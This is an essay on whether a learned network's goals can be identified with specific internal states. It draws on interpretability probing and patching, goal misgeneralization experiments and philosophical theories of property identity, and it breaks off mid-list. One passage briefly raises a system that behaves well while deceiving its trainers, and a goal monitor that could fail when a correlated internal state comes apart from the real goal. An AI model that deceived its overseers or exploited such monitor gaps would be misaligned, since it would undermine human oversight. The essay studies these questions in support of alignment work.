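# Can the goals of learned systems be identified with specific internal computational states?

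## What does it mean to say that a goal is an internal state?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying the numbers inside it and how they lead from input to output. People design the training that gives a network its behaviour, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this determines how the network learns, not what it learns. So if a network comes to aim at some outcome, that aim isn't written in any line of code. Researchers can infer it from the network's behaviour or look for it inside the network, and some think they have found such an aim there. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to "pinpoint internal goal representations" in a network of the kind they studied.

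The claim "we found the model's goal" can mean three different things. It may mean that the goal can be decoded from an internal state, so that someone who sees the state can tell what the network is aiming at. It may mean that the state helps to cause the network's behaviour. Or it may mean that the state is the goal, which people first knew under one description and now know under another. Experiments bear directly on the first two claims. Identity is a further claim, and a good deal of philosophy concerns what it would take for it to be true.

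This section uses "goal" in a thin sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees, whether or not anything so simple has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* describes a more complex case, a robot aeroplane that flies from Melbourne to Sydney. Its designer puts in something like a map, which serves as its belief, and something like the instruction "go to Sydney", which serves as its desire. Feedback corrects the course when the wind pushes the plane off it. We know where the aeroplane's goal is because the designer put it there, but we can't locate a learned system's goals that way.

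### Weights, activations and a mouse

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, layer by layer. The activations of one layer form a list, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern in which the numbers rise and fall together. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), there is a large body of evidence that language models represent features of their input as directions. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from the activations. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations partway through a computation to see how this affects the output. In activation patching, for example, the researcher copies in activations from a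 run on a different input.

In a hypothetical example, a small network takes in a picture of a maze and steers a mouse to a piece of cheese, one step at a time. In training, the cheese was always yellow. One of the network's middle layers contains a vector g, a handful of activations that vary with where the mouse is heading. They take one set of values when it is heading for the top left of the maze and another when it is heading for the bottom right.

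If a researcher trains a probe on g and can then name the mouse's destination, she has decoded the destination from g. If she overwrites g with its values from another maze, and the mouse heads for where the cheese was in that maze, she has shown that g helps cause the behaviour. The identity claim would be that aiming at that spot and having those values in g are the same state of the network.

The maze network recomputes g at every step, and g takes different values in different mazes, but the network's tendency to go for cheese (if that is what it goes for) stays the same. Chalmers distinguishes between occurrent and dispositional attitudes. Occurrent attitudes are active at a given time, and in a neural network they would be in the activations. Dispositional attitudes are mostly inactive but can become active, and they would be in the weights. His example of a dispositional attitude is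 the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person keeps while asleep. We can call a dispositional goal a "standing" goal. In the maze network, g is a candidate for the occurrent goal of reaching a particular spot. The standing goal of getting cheese, if it is anywhere, is in the weights that turn a picture into g and g into a move. It may be hard to isolate there, since some of those weights presumably also help the mouse avoid walls.

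### Decoding a goal and finding a cause

The three readings (decoding, causal role and identity) don't form a simple progression in which decoding is weak evidence of a causal role and a causal role is strong evidence of identity.

A decoding probe can succeed for the wrong reason. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a probe trained to read the target object's position from the representations of networks that control robots. If the only target in the training data was a red mug, the probe may have learned only to find the red mug. One can test this by changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and checking whether the same probe, without retraining, gives the bowl's position.

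A probe can also decode the right information from a state that doesn't affect the model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count simple shapes. In the final layers, probes on the image patches that contained a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet copying in activations from a picture with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but patching a single shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape run changed the answer from one to two. This was one network on one toy task, so it shows that decodability and causal effect can differ, but not how often they do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also found that deleting many of the features a probe relied on affected the probe but not the model's behaviour. In a study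 closer to goals, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a map of the surroundings from a language model, but patching in activations, one layer at a time, from runs with the goal or the agent elsewhere never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts.

Causing behaviour is not enough to make a state a goal either. Overwriting the activations that register walls would change where the mouse ends up, but nobody would call those activations its goal. Even a state that represents the right place may not be a goal. Chalmers distinguishes between concepts, beliefs and goals. Knowing that a system represents a war doesn't tell us whether it believes the war has happened or is trying to bring it about. In the training mazes the mouse is going to where the cheese is, so g might be the network's record of the cheese's location,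 like the aeroplane's map rather than its instruction. Overwriting g would redirect the mouse in either case, just as a false belief about where the food is sends a person to the wrong place.

### What identity adds

To say that g is the goal is to claim numerical identity, the relation a thing has only to itself. Two poodles can be alike in many ways without being numerically identical. The working test is Leibniz's law, which says that whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* treats this law as crucial to any grasp of the notion. In practice, people use it to show that two things are distinct, by finding something true of one and false of the other. The law rules out one version of the claim about the mouse. Between runs, when the network is computing nothing, it still has its standing goal (or so one would say,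 as with the sleeper and Paris), but there is no g, so the standing goal is not g.

A researcher may know that the mouse is after cheese and know nothing about g, but this doesn't show that the goal and g are different things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor to a medical school may know that the professor of anatomy hiccups in lectures and not know that the dean does, even though the professor is the dean. A harder objection is that goals and vectors seem to be the wrong sorts of thing to be identical. A list of numbers can't be frustrated the way a goal can, and it has a length, which the goal of reaching the cheese does not. Early opponents of the view that sensations are brain processes argued similarly that an after-image can be green although nothing in the brain is.

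Two clarifications help with this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature" both for the vehicle, the item inside the network that does the representing, and for the content, what it represents. The mouse's reaching the cheese is content and is not inside the network, so only the vehicle could be identical with g. The second clarification is Thomas Nagel's 1965 proposal, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, to identify my having a sensation with my body's being in a certain state, instead of identifying the sensation with a brain process. His opponents were largely unconvinced, but the formulation seems natural for goals. The claim would then be that the network's having the goal is identical with its being in a certain computational state.

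The claim that a goal is an internal state can be about particular cases or about kinds. Philosophers call these token identity and type identity, borrowing a distinction from words. The phrase "love and love and love" contains two word types and five word tokens. Token identity is the claim that each particular case of having a goal is a particular case of being in some computational state. On this view, the mouse's aiming at the top left corner on step three of this maze is g's having these values on that step, though in another network the same aim might be a case of something else. Type identity is the claim that a kind of goal is a kind of state, so that anything with that kind of goal is in that kind of state, and vice versa. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, type identity entails token identity but not the reverse.

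Token identity is a weak claim and not much use to an engineer, because it doesn't guarantee that tomorrow's instance of the goal will look like today's. Anyone who wants to read goals off activations needs some form of type identity. It can be limited to the one network being studied, but it must hold on inputs that are new to that network.

Several weaker relations are easy to confuse with identity.

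Even if an internal state g and the goal occurred together in every case anyone examined, they might still be two correlated things rather than one. J.J.C. Smart, who defended the identity of sensations with brain processes in 1959, conceded that no experiment could decide between his view and the view that sensations are separate by-products of the brain that have no effects. He preferred identity because it was simpler. Part of this applies to g. Although one clear counterexample would refute the identity, no amount of agreement would prove it, and at some point people would stop positing a goal separate from g because it explained nothing.

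The claim that g causes the mouse's behaviour is easily confused with the claim that g causes the mouse's goal. The first fits well with the view that g is the goal, since a goal ought to cause behaviour, but the second would rule that view out, because nothing causes itself.

In the most common sense of the term, a state realises a property when it has the typical causes and effects that go with that property. If the picture of the maze typically produces g, and g typically causes the mouse to go to the place in question, then g realises the aim of getting there. Philosophers disagree about whether the state with these causes and effects is itself the goal, or only the state that plays the goal's causal role in this network.

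Supervenience is the most abstract of these relations. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a forged El Greco that matches the original down to the last molecule. The forgery must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because those supervene on the molecules, but it need not fetch the same price. If goals supervene on weights and activations, then two networks that match in all of these must have the same goals. (Some philosophers would want to add facts about the network's surroundings or history.) This would not locate g in any particular part of the network, because the claim concerns all the weights and activations together. Even if goals supervened on a small part of the network, that would not make them identical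 to it. Every property supervenes on its own absence, though the two are not identical. For example, two things can't differ in whether they are red without differing in whether they are not red.

### When the cheese is no longer yellow

In every training maze, the goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the yellow thing" led to the same moves. They lead to different moves in a maze with a white cheese in one corner and a yellow ball in another. If the trained mouse repeatedly goes to the ball, it was presumably pursuing yellow things all along.

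This happens with real networks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it where the only objects were a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line was in its way. This preference for colour is not general to such networks. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the effect and showed that changing the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start training, can switch the agent's preference from colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on objects of various colours and shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to affect these agents'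 choices more than colour did. Their choices were also fairly consistent. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. So these agents do seem to have stable preferences that their training did not settle, and watching them in training would not have revealed what those preferences were.

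The maze with the ball distinguishes two cases that look the same in the training data. If the mouse heads for the ball and g has the values for the ball's corner, then g may well be the occurrent goal, and the researcher who labelled it "the cheese vector" was wrong only about its content. If g has those values but the mouse walks to the white cheese, then g was never the goal and only correlated with it in training because the cheese was yellow.

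This question matters in practice. Barez and colleagues warn that the usual safety measures, which work on behaviour, are not robust against a system that behaves well because it is deceiving its trainers. Williams and colleagues describe one major hope for interpretability, that it will detect misaligned processing that outward behaviour does not reveal. If goals are internal states, that hope at least makes sense, because the network contains something to find before it acts. Suppose engineers build an alarm that monitors g. If g merely accompanied the goal in training, the alarm has been shown to work only in conditions where the two occurred together, and it may fail in the new situation for which they built it. If g is the goal, that particular failure cannot happen, though the engineers would still have to know whether g's values mean cheese or yellow.

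## Are two properties the same if they occur together in every possible case?

If having a certain goal just is being in a certain computational state, then what looked like two properties are one. A popular test for this is whether anything could have one of them and lack the other. In symbols:

F = G if and only if □∀x(Fx ↔ Gx)

Here ∀x means "for every thing x", ↔ means "if and only if", and □ means "in every possible case". Philosophers call F and G necessarily coextensive when they meet the condition on the right. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, calls the criterion the modal theory and lists Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis and Frank Jackson among its proponents. Moberger (2019), in *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, calls it Hume's dictum.

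It is fairly safe to say that if F and G are the same property, then nothing could have one without the other, at least if identical things could not have been distinct. The controversial half of the criterion is the converse, that F and G are the same property if nothing could have one without the other.

Two properties can occur together in every actual case without occurring together in every possible case. The stock example, repeated in Guigon (2015), *Coextension and Identity*, is that all and only the creatures with hearts have kidneys. An animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible, so on the modal theory these are two properties. Laws of nature can make the connection between properties stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Wiedemann–Franz law, which links a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. As long as the law holds,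 two pieces of metal at the same temperature can't differ in one and match in the other. But if the law could have been different, some possible pieces of metal do. The connection between the surface area and volume of a perfect sphere is stronger still, because no change in the laws would separate them.

The link between cheese and yellow in the maze network's training is weaker than any of these, since white cheese exists. The link between g and the mouse's destination might be stronger. Suppose that, for every possible input picture, g takes its top-left values if and only if the mouse is heading for the top left. The trained weights then link g to the destination much as a law of nature links the two conductivities. Different weights would break this link, just as different laws would break the link between the conductivities. So g and the destination can agree on every input without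 agreeing in every possible case, unless we count only the cases in which the network has these weights.

### Classes of possible things

Lewis accepted the criterion because he took a property to be the class of everything that has it, in this and other possible worlds (Lewis 1983, *New Work for a Theory of Universals*). Being a donkey, for example, is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. Classes with the same members are the same class, so properties that occur together in every possible case are the same property. Having a heart and having a kidney are still different properties, even if every actual creature with one has the other, because some possible creatures have hearts but no kidneys.

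Those creatures can be members of a set only if they exist, and Lewis did hold that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Few philosophers have agreed. Guigon, writing on behalf of those who explain properties through the things that have them, would rather do without real other worlds and accept that "has a heart" and "has kidneys" attribute the same property.

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson argues that properties that occur together in every possible case are the same, without assuming that other possible worlds are as real as ours. He thinks of properties as ways things might be. If no possible thing is one way without being the other, it is hard to see how these could be two different ways. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes him calling the reason to identify such properties "strong but not apodictic", meaning not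 conclusive. Marshall adds that the theory is easy to state, uses notions we understand reasonably well, and posits fewer properties than its rivals.

### How supervenience leads to identity

Suppose that goals strongly supervene on computational states: whenever a system has a goal, it also has some computational property that guarantees the goal in every possible case. In the 1980s Jaegwon Kim drew attention to the fact that one can then construct a computational property that is necessarily coextensive with having the goal, a consequence many supporters of supervenience had not wanted. Here is the construction for the goal of reaching cheese.

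1. Take one possible system that has the goal, and write out its complete computational state, with every weight, every activation and every connection. Call the property of being in that state D1.
2. D1 includes whichever computational property guarantees the goal, so anything in D1 has the goal.
3. Do the same for every other possible system that has the goal. This gives D2, D3 and so on, probably without end.
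4. Let D* be the property of being in D1 or D2 or D3 or any of the rest.
5. Anything with the goal has D*, because its own state is on the list. Anything with D* has the goal, because every state on the list guarantees it.

In every possible case, therefore, a system has the goal if and only if it has D*, and on the modal theory having the goal and having D* are one property. Jackson used the same construction in ethics, where each D is a complete description of a possible world that contains some right act. He concluded that rightness is a descriptive property.

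This argument bears on goals and computation only if D* is a computational property. Each of D1, D2 and D3 clearly is, but the argument also requires that joining any number of computational properties with "or", even infinitely many, gives another computational property. It needs a similar assumption about "and" and "not" to describe a complete state in D1. Without assumptions like these, supervenience doesn't guarantee a single matching property. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the only base properties are P and Q, and the higher-level property is being both P and Q. Two things can't differ in the higher-level property without differing in P or in Q, so it supervenes on them, but neither P nor Q alone guarantees it.

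There are reasons to be wary of the assumption. Philosophers who think of properties as universals, entities literally shared by everything that has them, often deny that there are disjunctive properties. People also don't usually count every combination of properties in a family as another member of that family. For example, cats are neither igneous nor sedimentary nor metamorphic, but nobody thinks this gives them a geological property. Unrestricted combination would also yield properties that nothing could have, such as being both F and not F. This worry seems less serious here, because every state on the list in Kim's construction is one that some possible system is in.

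The conclusion also can't be stronger than the supervenience claim it rests on. If goals supervene on computational states only given the actual laws of nature, then D* and the goal are coextensive only given those laws. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's result requires stronger and more doubtful supervenience claims than the one Jackson cites. Step 3 also treats states from other possible worlds as guaranteeing the goal in every world, which works only if what is necessary in one possible world is necessary in all of them. Most philosophers grant this, but some who want supervenience without identity do not.

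### Sixteen states

A small case shows how little the identity with D* amounts to. Suppose that a network has just four units that matter, each of them on or off, so that it has 2⁴ = 16 possible states. Suppose too that the state settles whether the network is aiming at the cheese. Each state can be in or out of a set, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of states. Exactly one of them contains all the states in which the network is aiming at the cheese and no others.

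That set might be the eight states in which the first unit is on. In that case, a researcher who says that the first unit is the goal has made a discovery. But the set might equally be 0010, 0111, 1001 and 1100, for which there's no obvious rule shorter than the list. On the modal theory, if we consider only this network, the goal is identical with a computational property in both cases. Anyone who accepts supervenience and the assumption about "or" could have inferred, without looking inside the network, that such a property exists.

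So supervenience is enough to make the goal identical with some computational property, and the interesting question is whether that property is specific and simple. Few such properties are simple. With four on-off units, there are 65,536 sets of states, but only 3⁴ = 81 of them can be defined by fixing some units and ignoring the others, as in "first unit on, third unit off", because each unit can be on, off or ignored. A linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the units passes a cut-off, can pick out 1,882 of the sets, or about 3%. With five units, it can pick out 94,572 of about 4.3 billion, or roughly one in 45,000. If a linear probe gets the goal right in every state, we therefore learn a good deal that doesn't follow from supervenience alone. A network with a thousand on-off units has about 10³⁰¹ states, so the only answer anyone could write down is a short rule.

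Lewis counted any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous, so properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things share infinitely many properties, almost all of them irrelevant to what causes what. He therefore wanted to distinguish a small minority of natural properties, the ones that make things resemble each other and give them their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis took it to be objective. He accepted that everyone in pain shares the property of being in some state or other that plays the causal role of pain, though presumably not the same state in everyone. But he didn't think a universal corresponded to this shared property.

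Stratton-Lake makes a related objection to Jackson. Even if "right" and the endless description D* pick out one property, he argues, this shows only that two labels have a single referent, as when people learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus. It doesn't follow that the property is descriptive. For that, he thinks, all right acts would have to be alike in some descriptive way. In the case of water, by contrast, chemists investigated samples and found what they had in common, and only then could they say that nothing could be water without being H₂O. They didn't conclude that water is H₂O by first constructing a predicate that was bound to be coextensive with "is water".

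A defender of the modal theory can reply that if D* is descriptive and rightness is D*, then rightness is descriptive by Leibniz's law. That seems correct as far as it goes, but it turns on whether a property counts as descriptive merely because some description, however disorderly, picks it out. For goals, the example of water is the better model anyway. A researcher who examines cases of cheese-seeking and finds that the same direction in activation space is active in all of them has learned what they have in common, while someone who has proved that D* exists has not. (Whether a property like D* can be a genuine kind, one that supports predictions, is a question about multiple realisation.)

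How simple a description is also depends on which quantities it can refer to. The first two units agree, both on or both off, in eight states, and no linear probe on the four units can pick out this set. But if the next layer of the network has a unit that comes on exactly when those two agree, the same set can be described as "that unit is on". This short description reflects how the network itself processes the four units, which gives some reason to prefer descriptions in terms of quantities that later layers use.

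### Triangles and trilaterals

The standard objection to the modal theory is that it treats different properties as the same. Every possible closed, straight-sided figure with three angles has three sides, and vice versa. Yet being triangular seems to be about angles and being trilateral about sides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* describes Sam, who believes that he has drawn a triangle but doesn't believe that he has drawn a closed three-sided shape. If the properties are the same, it is hard to see how his beliefs can differ. The problem is worse for properties that everything has necessarily, because the theory counts them all as one property, including being such that 2 + 2 = 4 and being either dancing or not dancing.

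Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it is "between necessarily equivalent contents", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) puts it. A hyperintensional view of properties would allow triangularity and trilaterality to be different properties. Such a view needs a limit on which differences count. If every difference in wording counted, being red and triangular would be a different property from being triangular and red, which few people want to say. One middle course is the structured theory, on which facts are built out of parts, as sentences are. Angularity is then part of the fact that a wire is triangular, but not part of the fact that it is trilateral. Marshall objects that nobody has shown that facts are built like sentences rather than like pictures, and a picture of a triangle is also a picture of a trilateral.

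In *About Property Identity*, Cusmariu thinks that properties need no special criterion of identity, because Leibniz's law applies to them as it does to everything else. Being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle have the same instances, but they are two properties if something is true of one and not of the other. This is right, but it doesn't settle much, because the two sides disagree about whether anything is true of only one of them.

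Defenders of the modal theory usually say that the difference lies in our words and concepts. Guigon argues that a difference in meaning doesn't show a difference in property. For example, before chemistry, "water" and "H₂O" would have had different associations, though both stood for the same thing. On this view, we need coarse properties to describe the world and finer-grained concepts to describe what Sam thinks. Lewis held a similar view in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Problems for Concretism*, he thought that there are several legitimate conceptions of properties, and that we can construct finer-grained properties out of sets wherever they are useful.

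It is useful to distinguish goals finely, since someone could want to draw a triangle without wanting, under that description, to draw a trilateral. But this is a difference in the contents of two goals, and it need not conflict with the modal theory of properties. If Sam could have one desire without the other, then *wanting to draw a triangle* and *wanting to draw a trilateral* do not occur together in every possible case, so they are two properties under the modal theory itself. The example does rule out the idea that the content of a desire is only a coarse property, the one that triangles and trilaterals share.

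### A machine that counts angles

In *Why Logically Equivalent Predicates May Pick out Different Properties*, Elliott Sober (1982) tried to show that the difference between triangles and trilaterals is in the world and not just in our heads. He imagined a machine that sorts pieces of wire with two detectors in sequence. The first lets a wire through only if it is a closed figure with straight sides. The second lets straight-sided pieces through only if they have exactly three angles. This second detector responds to angles and not to sides, because it would let through an open figure made of four straight segments, which has three angles, but would stop the same figure if someone closed it.

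Suppose a triangular piece of wire goes into Sober's machine at one end and comes out at the other. Sober held that it comes out because it is a closed straight-sided figure with three angles, not because it is one with three sides. If he is right, the two properties differ in what they cause, so by Leibniz's law they are different properties.

Marshall first replies that by the time the wire is in the second detector, the only feature of its shape that matters to this effect is that it has three angles. Whether it is closed and straight-sided is then as irrelevant as whether it is blue. But a figure can have three angles without having three sides, as the open figure shows, so these two properties are not necessarily coextensive. At that stage, then, Sober doesn't have a pair of necessarily coextensive properties with different effects.

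At the earlier stage, when the wire enters the machine, the fact that it is a closed straight-sided figure and the fact that it has three angles jointly cause it to come out. Sober also needs the single fact that the wire is triangular to be a cause, and the fact that it is trilateral not to be one. If the conjunction of two joint causes is itself a cause, then being trilateral is a cause too, because on the modal theory the fact that the wire is trilateral *is* that conjunction. Anyone who denies this has already assumed that the modal theory is false. If instead a fact is a cause when the effect would not have happened without it, being trilateral is still a cause, because at least one of the detectors would have stopped the wire had it not been trilateral.

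This reply seems good. It doesn't prove the modal theory, but it explains why Sober's machine looks like a counterexample. We correctly notice that one part of the machine counts angles, and then we attribute that to the whole machine.

The same mistake is easy to make with a neural network. Suppose a network sorts drawings of closed figures into triangles and everything else, and a researcher wonders whether it detects three angles or three sides. She can't find out by testing it on closed figures with straight sides. But she can give it an open figure with four strokes and three corners, or look for activations that vary with the number of corners and overwrite them. If she finds that the network contains a count of corners, she has found a real difference between it and a network that counts sides, and she can describe that difference without hyperintensional properties. Containing a count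 of corners and containing a count of sides are different computational properties even on the modal theory, because a network could have either without the other.

Something similar could happen with a goal. Suppose one mouse aims to take as few steps as possible to the cheese, and another aims to waste as few steps as possible, where wasted steps are those beyond the number the shortest route needs. In any given maze the shortest route has a fixed length, so both aims rank all the possible routes in the same way. If both mice are competent, neither will do anything that the other would not. But if the first keeps a running total of steps and the second a running total of wasted steps, a monitor built for one would give wrong readings on the other. It is still unclear whether the two mice have the same goal. The outcomes they aim at are necessarily equivalent, but arguably a system could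 have either aim without the other, as Sam could with his desires. The answer makes no difference to predicting which routes the mice take.

The yellow cheese problem is different. Being cheese and being yellow are distinct properties on any of these views, so the engineer lacks data, and a finer theory of properties won't help her.

### Sameness of causal powers

Sober's argument assumes that properties with different effects are different properties. That assumption could be developed into a criterion for when properties are the same. Peter Achinstein had already appealed to causation against the modal theory in 1974, and in 1980 Sydney Shoemaker proposed that properties are identical when they have the same causal role. The Internet Encyclopedia formulates the criterion as follows: P and Q are the same if and only if they have all the same causes and effects. For example, to have a mass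 of one kilogram is to have whatever property makes an object require a force of one newton to accelerate at one metre per second squared when there is no friction.

Shoemaker's view has an obvious appeal for anyone who studies networks, since interventions can reveal causes and effects. But applying it to activations takes some care, because the effect of a value of 0.7 in some unit depends on the weights that come after it. The view is best understood in terms of conditional powers, meaning what a property would bring about in combination with various others. The value 0.7 has the power to send the mouse left given some later weights and right given others.

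Quidditism, the rival of Shoemaker's view, holds that a property's identity does not depend on what the property does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity of Properties* explains, two worlds could then have exactly the same pattern of causes while different properties play the causal roles. This dispute is mainly about the basic properties of physics. It bears on goals only if a goal could keep its identity after losing everything that made it a goal, which is hard to believe of something as tied to behaviour as aiming at cheese.

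The causal criterion doesn't apply to properties that have no causes or effects, which may include mathematical properties. Having the same powers is also not enough to make two properties identical. Suppose that property A gives a thing one set of powers and property B gives it another, but B's contribution cancels out when a thing has both. The combined property A-and-B could then give exactly the powers that A gives alone. By the criterion, A-and-B would be the same property as A, although a thing could have A without having B.

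Two different states of a network could have the same effects. For example, one unit might make the mouse go up when it is on, while a second makes a light flash, but the first unit, when on, prevents the flash. With both units on, the mouse goes up and no light flashes, just as when only the first is on. Yet these are plainly different states, and an experimenter can switch between them. A defender of the criterion might answer that the states differ in their causes, since something has to turn the second unit on, or in what would happen if someone then turned the first unit off. Those answers look promising in this case, but they make the criterion harder to apply, because an experimenter has to check what leads to a state and what would happen under further changes, as well as what the state ordinarily does.

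### What this means for g

Consider the claim that for the mouse to aim at the top left corner is for g to have its top-left values. On the modal theory, a single possible case of one without the other refutes this claim, and such cases are easy to construct if we can change the network. If we cut every connection leading out of g, the vector would still take its top-left values, but the mouse would wander, and it would be odd to say that it was aiming at the corner. A larger network with no counterpart of g could also head for the top left. So aiming at that corner, in general, can't be the same property as having those values in g. At most it is some much broader property, like D*, with g as one entry on a very long list.

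If we hold the network and its weights fixed, we exclude these cases, and the claim becomes reasonable. It then requires that, for every input and every setting of the other activations, the network has the aim exactly when g has its top-left values. On a hyperintensional view even that would not be enough, though there's no agreement about what else is needed.

Under the causal criterion, the experimenter has to compare the causes and effects of the aim with those of the values. Suppose the network keeps a second copy of the destination in a later layer, and this copy keeps steering the mouse to the top left for several steps after someone has overwritten g. The aim would then have effects that g lacks, so g would be at most a part of the aim, even if the two had always occurred together on ordinary pictures of mazes.

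## Can a goal be an internal state as a matter of contingent fact?

A network without g could still head for the top left corner, so aiming at that corner can't be the same thing as having g's top-left values in every possible case. But g might still be the goal in this one network, much as somebody's table might be an old packing case, even though most tables aren't packing cases and this one didn't have to be.

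The packing case example comes from U.T. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), which uses it to distinguish two meanings of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but someone has to look to learn that the table is a packing case. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" also called for investigation, like "lightning is a motion of electric charges". He didn't think a correlation would be enough to establish it, since the tides follow the phases of the moon but are not the moon. With lightning, the moving charges also explain why people report a flash, and Place took this to be why we speak of one event and not two.

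In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) explained how people could have talked about brain processes for centuries without knowing it. Someone who says that there is somebody in the room may be reporting the presence of a doctor, even if she has never heard of doctors. Similarly, Smart thought, a person who reports an orange after-image means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange. Her report is "topic-neutral" because it leaves open whether what is going on in her is physical.

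Neither Place nor Smart meant this theory to cover goals. Place thought that wanting and intending were dispositions to behave in certain ways, and Polger's *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* describes Smart as inclined to a similar view of belief. Lewis made it possible to extend the theory to goals. He also tried to show that the identity follows from the evidence, whereas Smart had argued only that it was the simplest thing to believe.

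### The bicycle lock

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, compares experiences to the state of a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is defined by what typically causes it (setting the right combination) and what it typically causes (the lock opens when gently pulled). If we take the lock apart, we find a row of slotted discs. Setting the right combination typically lines up the slots, and the lock then typically opens when pulled. The alignment of the slots therefore has the causes and effects that define being unlocked, so in these locks the two are the same state. A lock of another make might have no discs, in which case its being unlocked would be some other internal state.

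Lewis calls such a pattern of typical causes and effects a causal role, and the state that in fact has them is the role's occupant. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, sets out the argument in three lines. With the mouse's goal in place of a mental state and g in place of a neural state, it runs:

- The mouse's goal = the occupant of role R (by the definition of "goal").
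- g = the occupant of role R (by experiment).
- Therefore, the mouse's goal = g.

Smart's appeal to simplicity lets his opponents keep believing in two things if they are willing to accept a less simple theory. Lewis thought that anyone who accepts the definition and the experimental result has to accept the conclusion, because two things that are each identical with a third are identical with each other.

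Lewis argues that having certain effects is part of the definition of pain. This rules out the view that pain always accompanies a certain brain state but has no effects of its own. A probe attached to the maze network is like a machine's "power on" light, which may come on whenever the current flows but doesn't make the motor turn. The probe's output is not the goal, however reliably it matches the mouse's destination, because it does not move the mouse.

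This reply makes the large assumption that physical events never need a non-physical explanation. The corresponding assumption is easy to accept for a neural network, because each move is calculated from the picture, the weights and the activations. If the mouse's goal helps to cause its moves, the goal has to be part of that calculation.

Lewis's 1966 argument was about experiences, but he suggested treating dispositions the same way. On the view Place favoured, wanting cheese is just being disposed to go for it in suitable circumstances, and no internal state has to be the want. If we redefine the want as whatever state typically causes this behaviour, the want becomes a real cause of it. The want can also exist when something prevents its usual effects, so a paralysed mouse can want cheese.

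### A detective story

Goals are harder to define than the state of a lock, because what a goal leads someone to do depends on their other internal states. The mouse's destination doesn't determine its next step unless the network also registers where the walls are. It seems we can't define either the goal or the map of the walls without the other.

Lewis's solution starts with a story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17, X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before and the detective doesn't define them, but the guests understand them because the story gives each one a role. Suppose they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is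 Mustard. They accept these identities because they follow from what they have learned, not because three conspirators make a simpler explanation than six.

The same method works for any theory that introduces new terms. Lewis calls the new terms T-terms and the words people already understood O-terms. O-terms can include mathematics and words like "because", not only words for things people can observe. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) explains the two groups as the troublesome terms and the okay ones, and describes how philosophers have since applied the method to many kinds of troublesome vocabulary.

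1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T[t], where t stands for the list of new terms t₁, t₂, ... tₙ.
2. Replace each new term with a variable. This gives T[x], which contains only words that people already understood. Any list of things that makes T[x] true is a realisation of the theory.
3. Put "there are some things such that" in front. The result, ∃x T[x], is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher F.P. Ramsey. For the detective, it is the same story told about three unnamed people.
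4. Strengthen this to "there is exactly one list of things such that", or ∃!x T[x].
5. Define the new terms all at once: t = the unique x such that T[x].

The definition is not circular, because its right-hand side contains none of the new terms. It also leaves open what sort of thing the occupants are, so they might be people, hormones or vectors.

Lewis admits that nobody introduced words for mental states in this way. He says it is a myth that our ancestors invented a theory of mental states to explain behaviour. But he thinks it may be a good myth, in the sense that the words mean what they would have meant if it were true.

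### The goal role of the mouse

To apply this to the maze network, we need a small theory with two new terms, "goal" and "map". It might consist of five conditions:

1. The picture of the maze typically causes the goal state, which takes a different value for each place in the maze.
2. The picture also typically causes the map state, which varies with the layout of the walls and the mouse's own position.
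3. The goal state and the map state together typically cause the mouse to step along an open route to the place that goes with the goal state's value.
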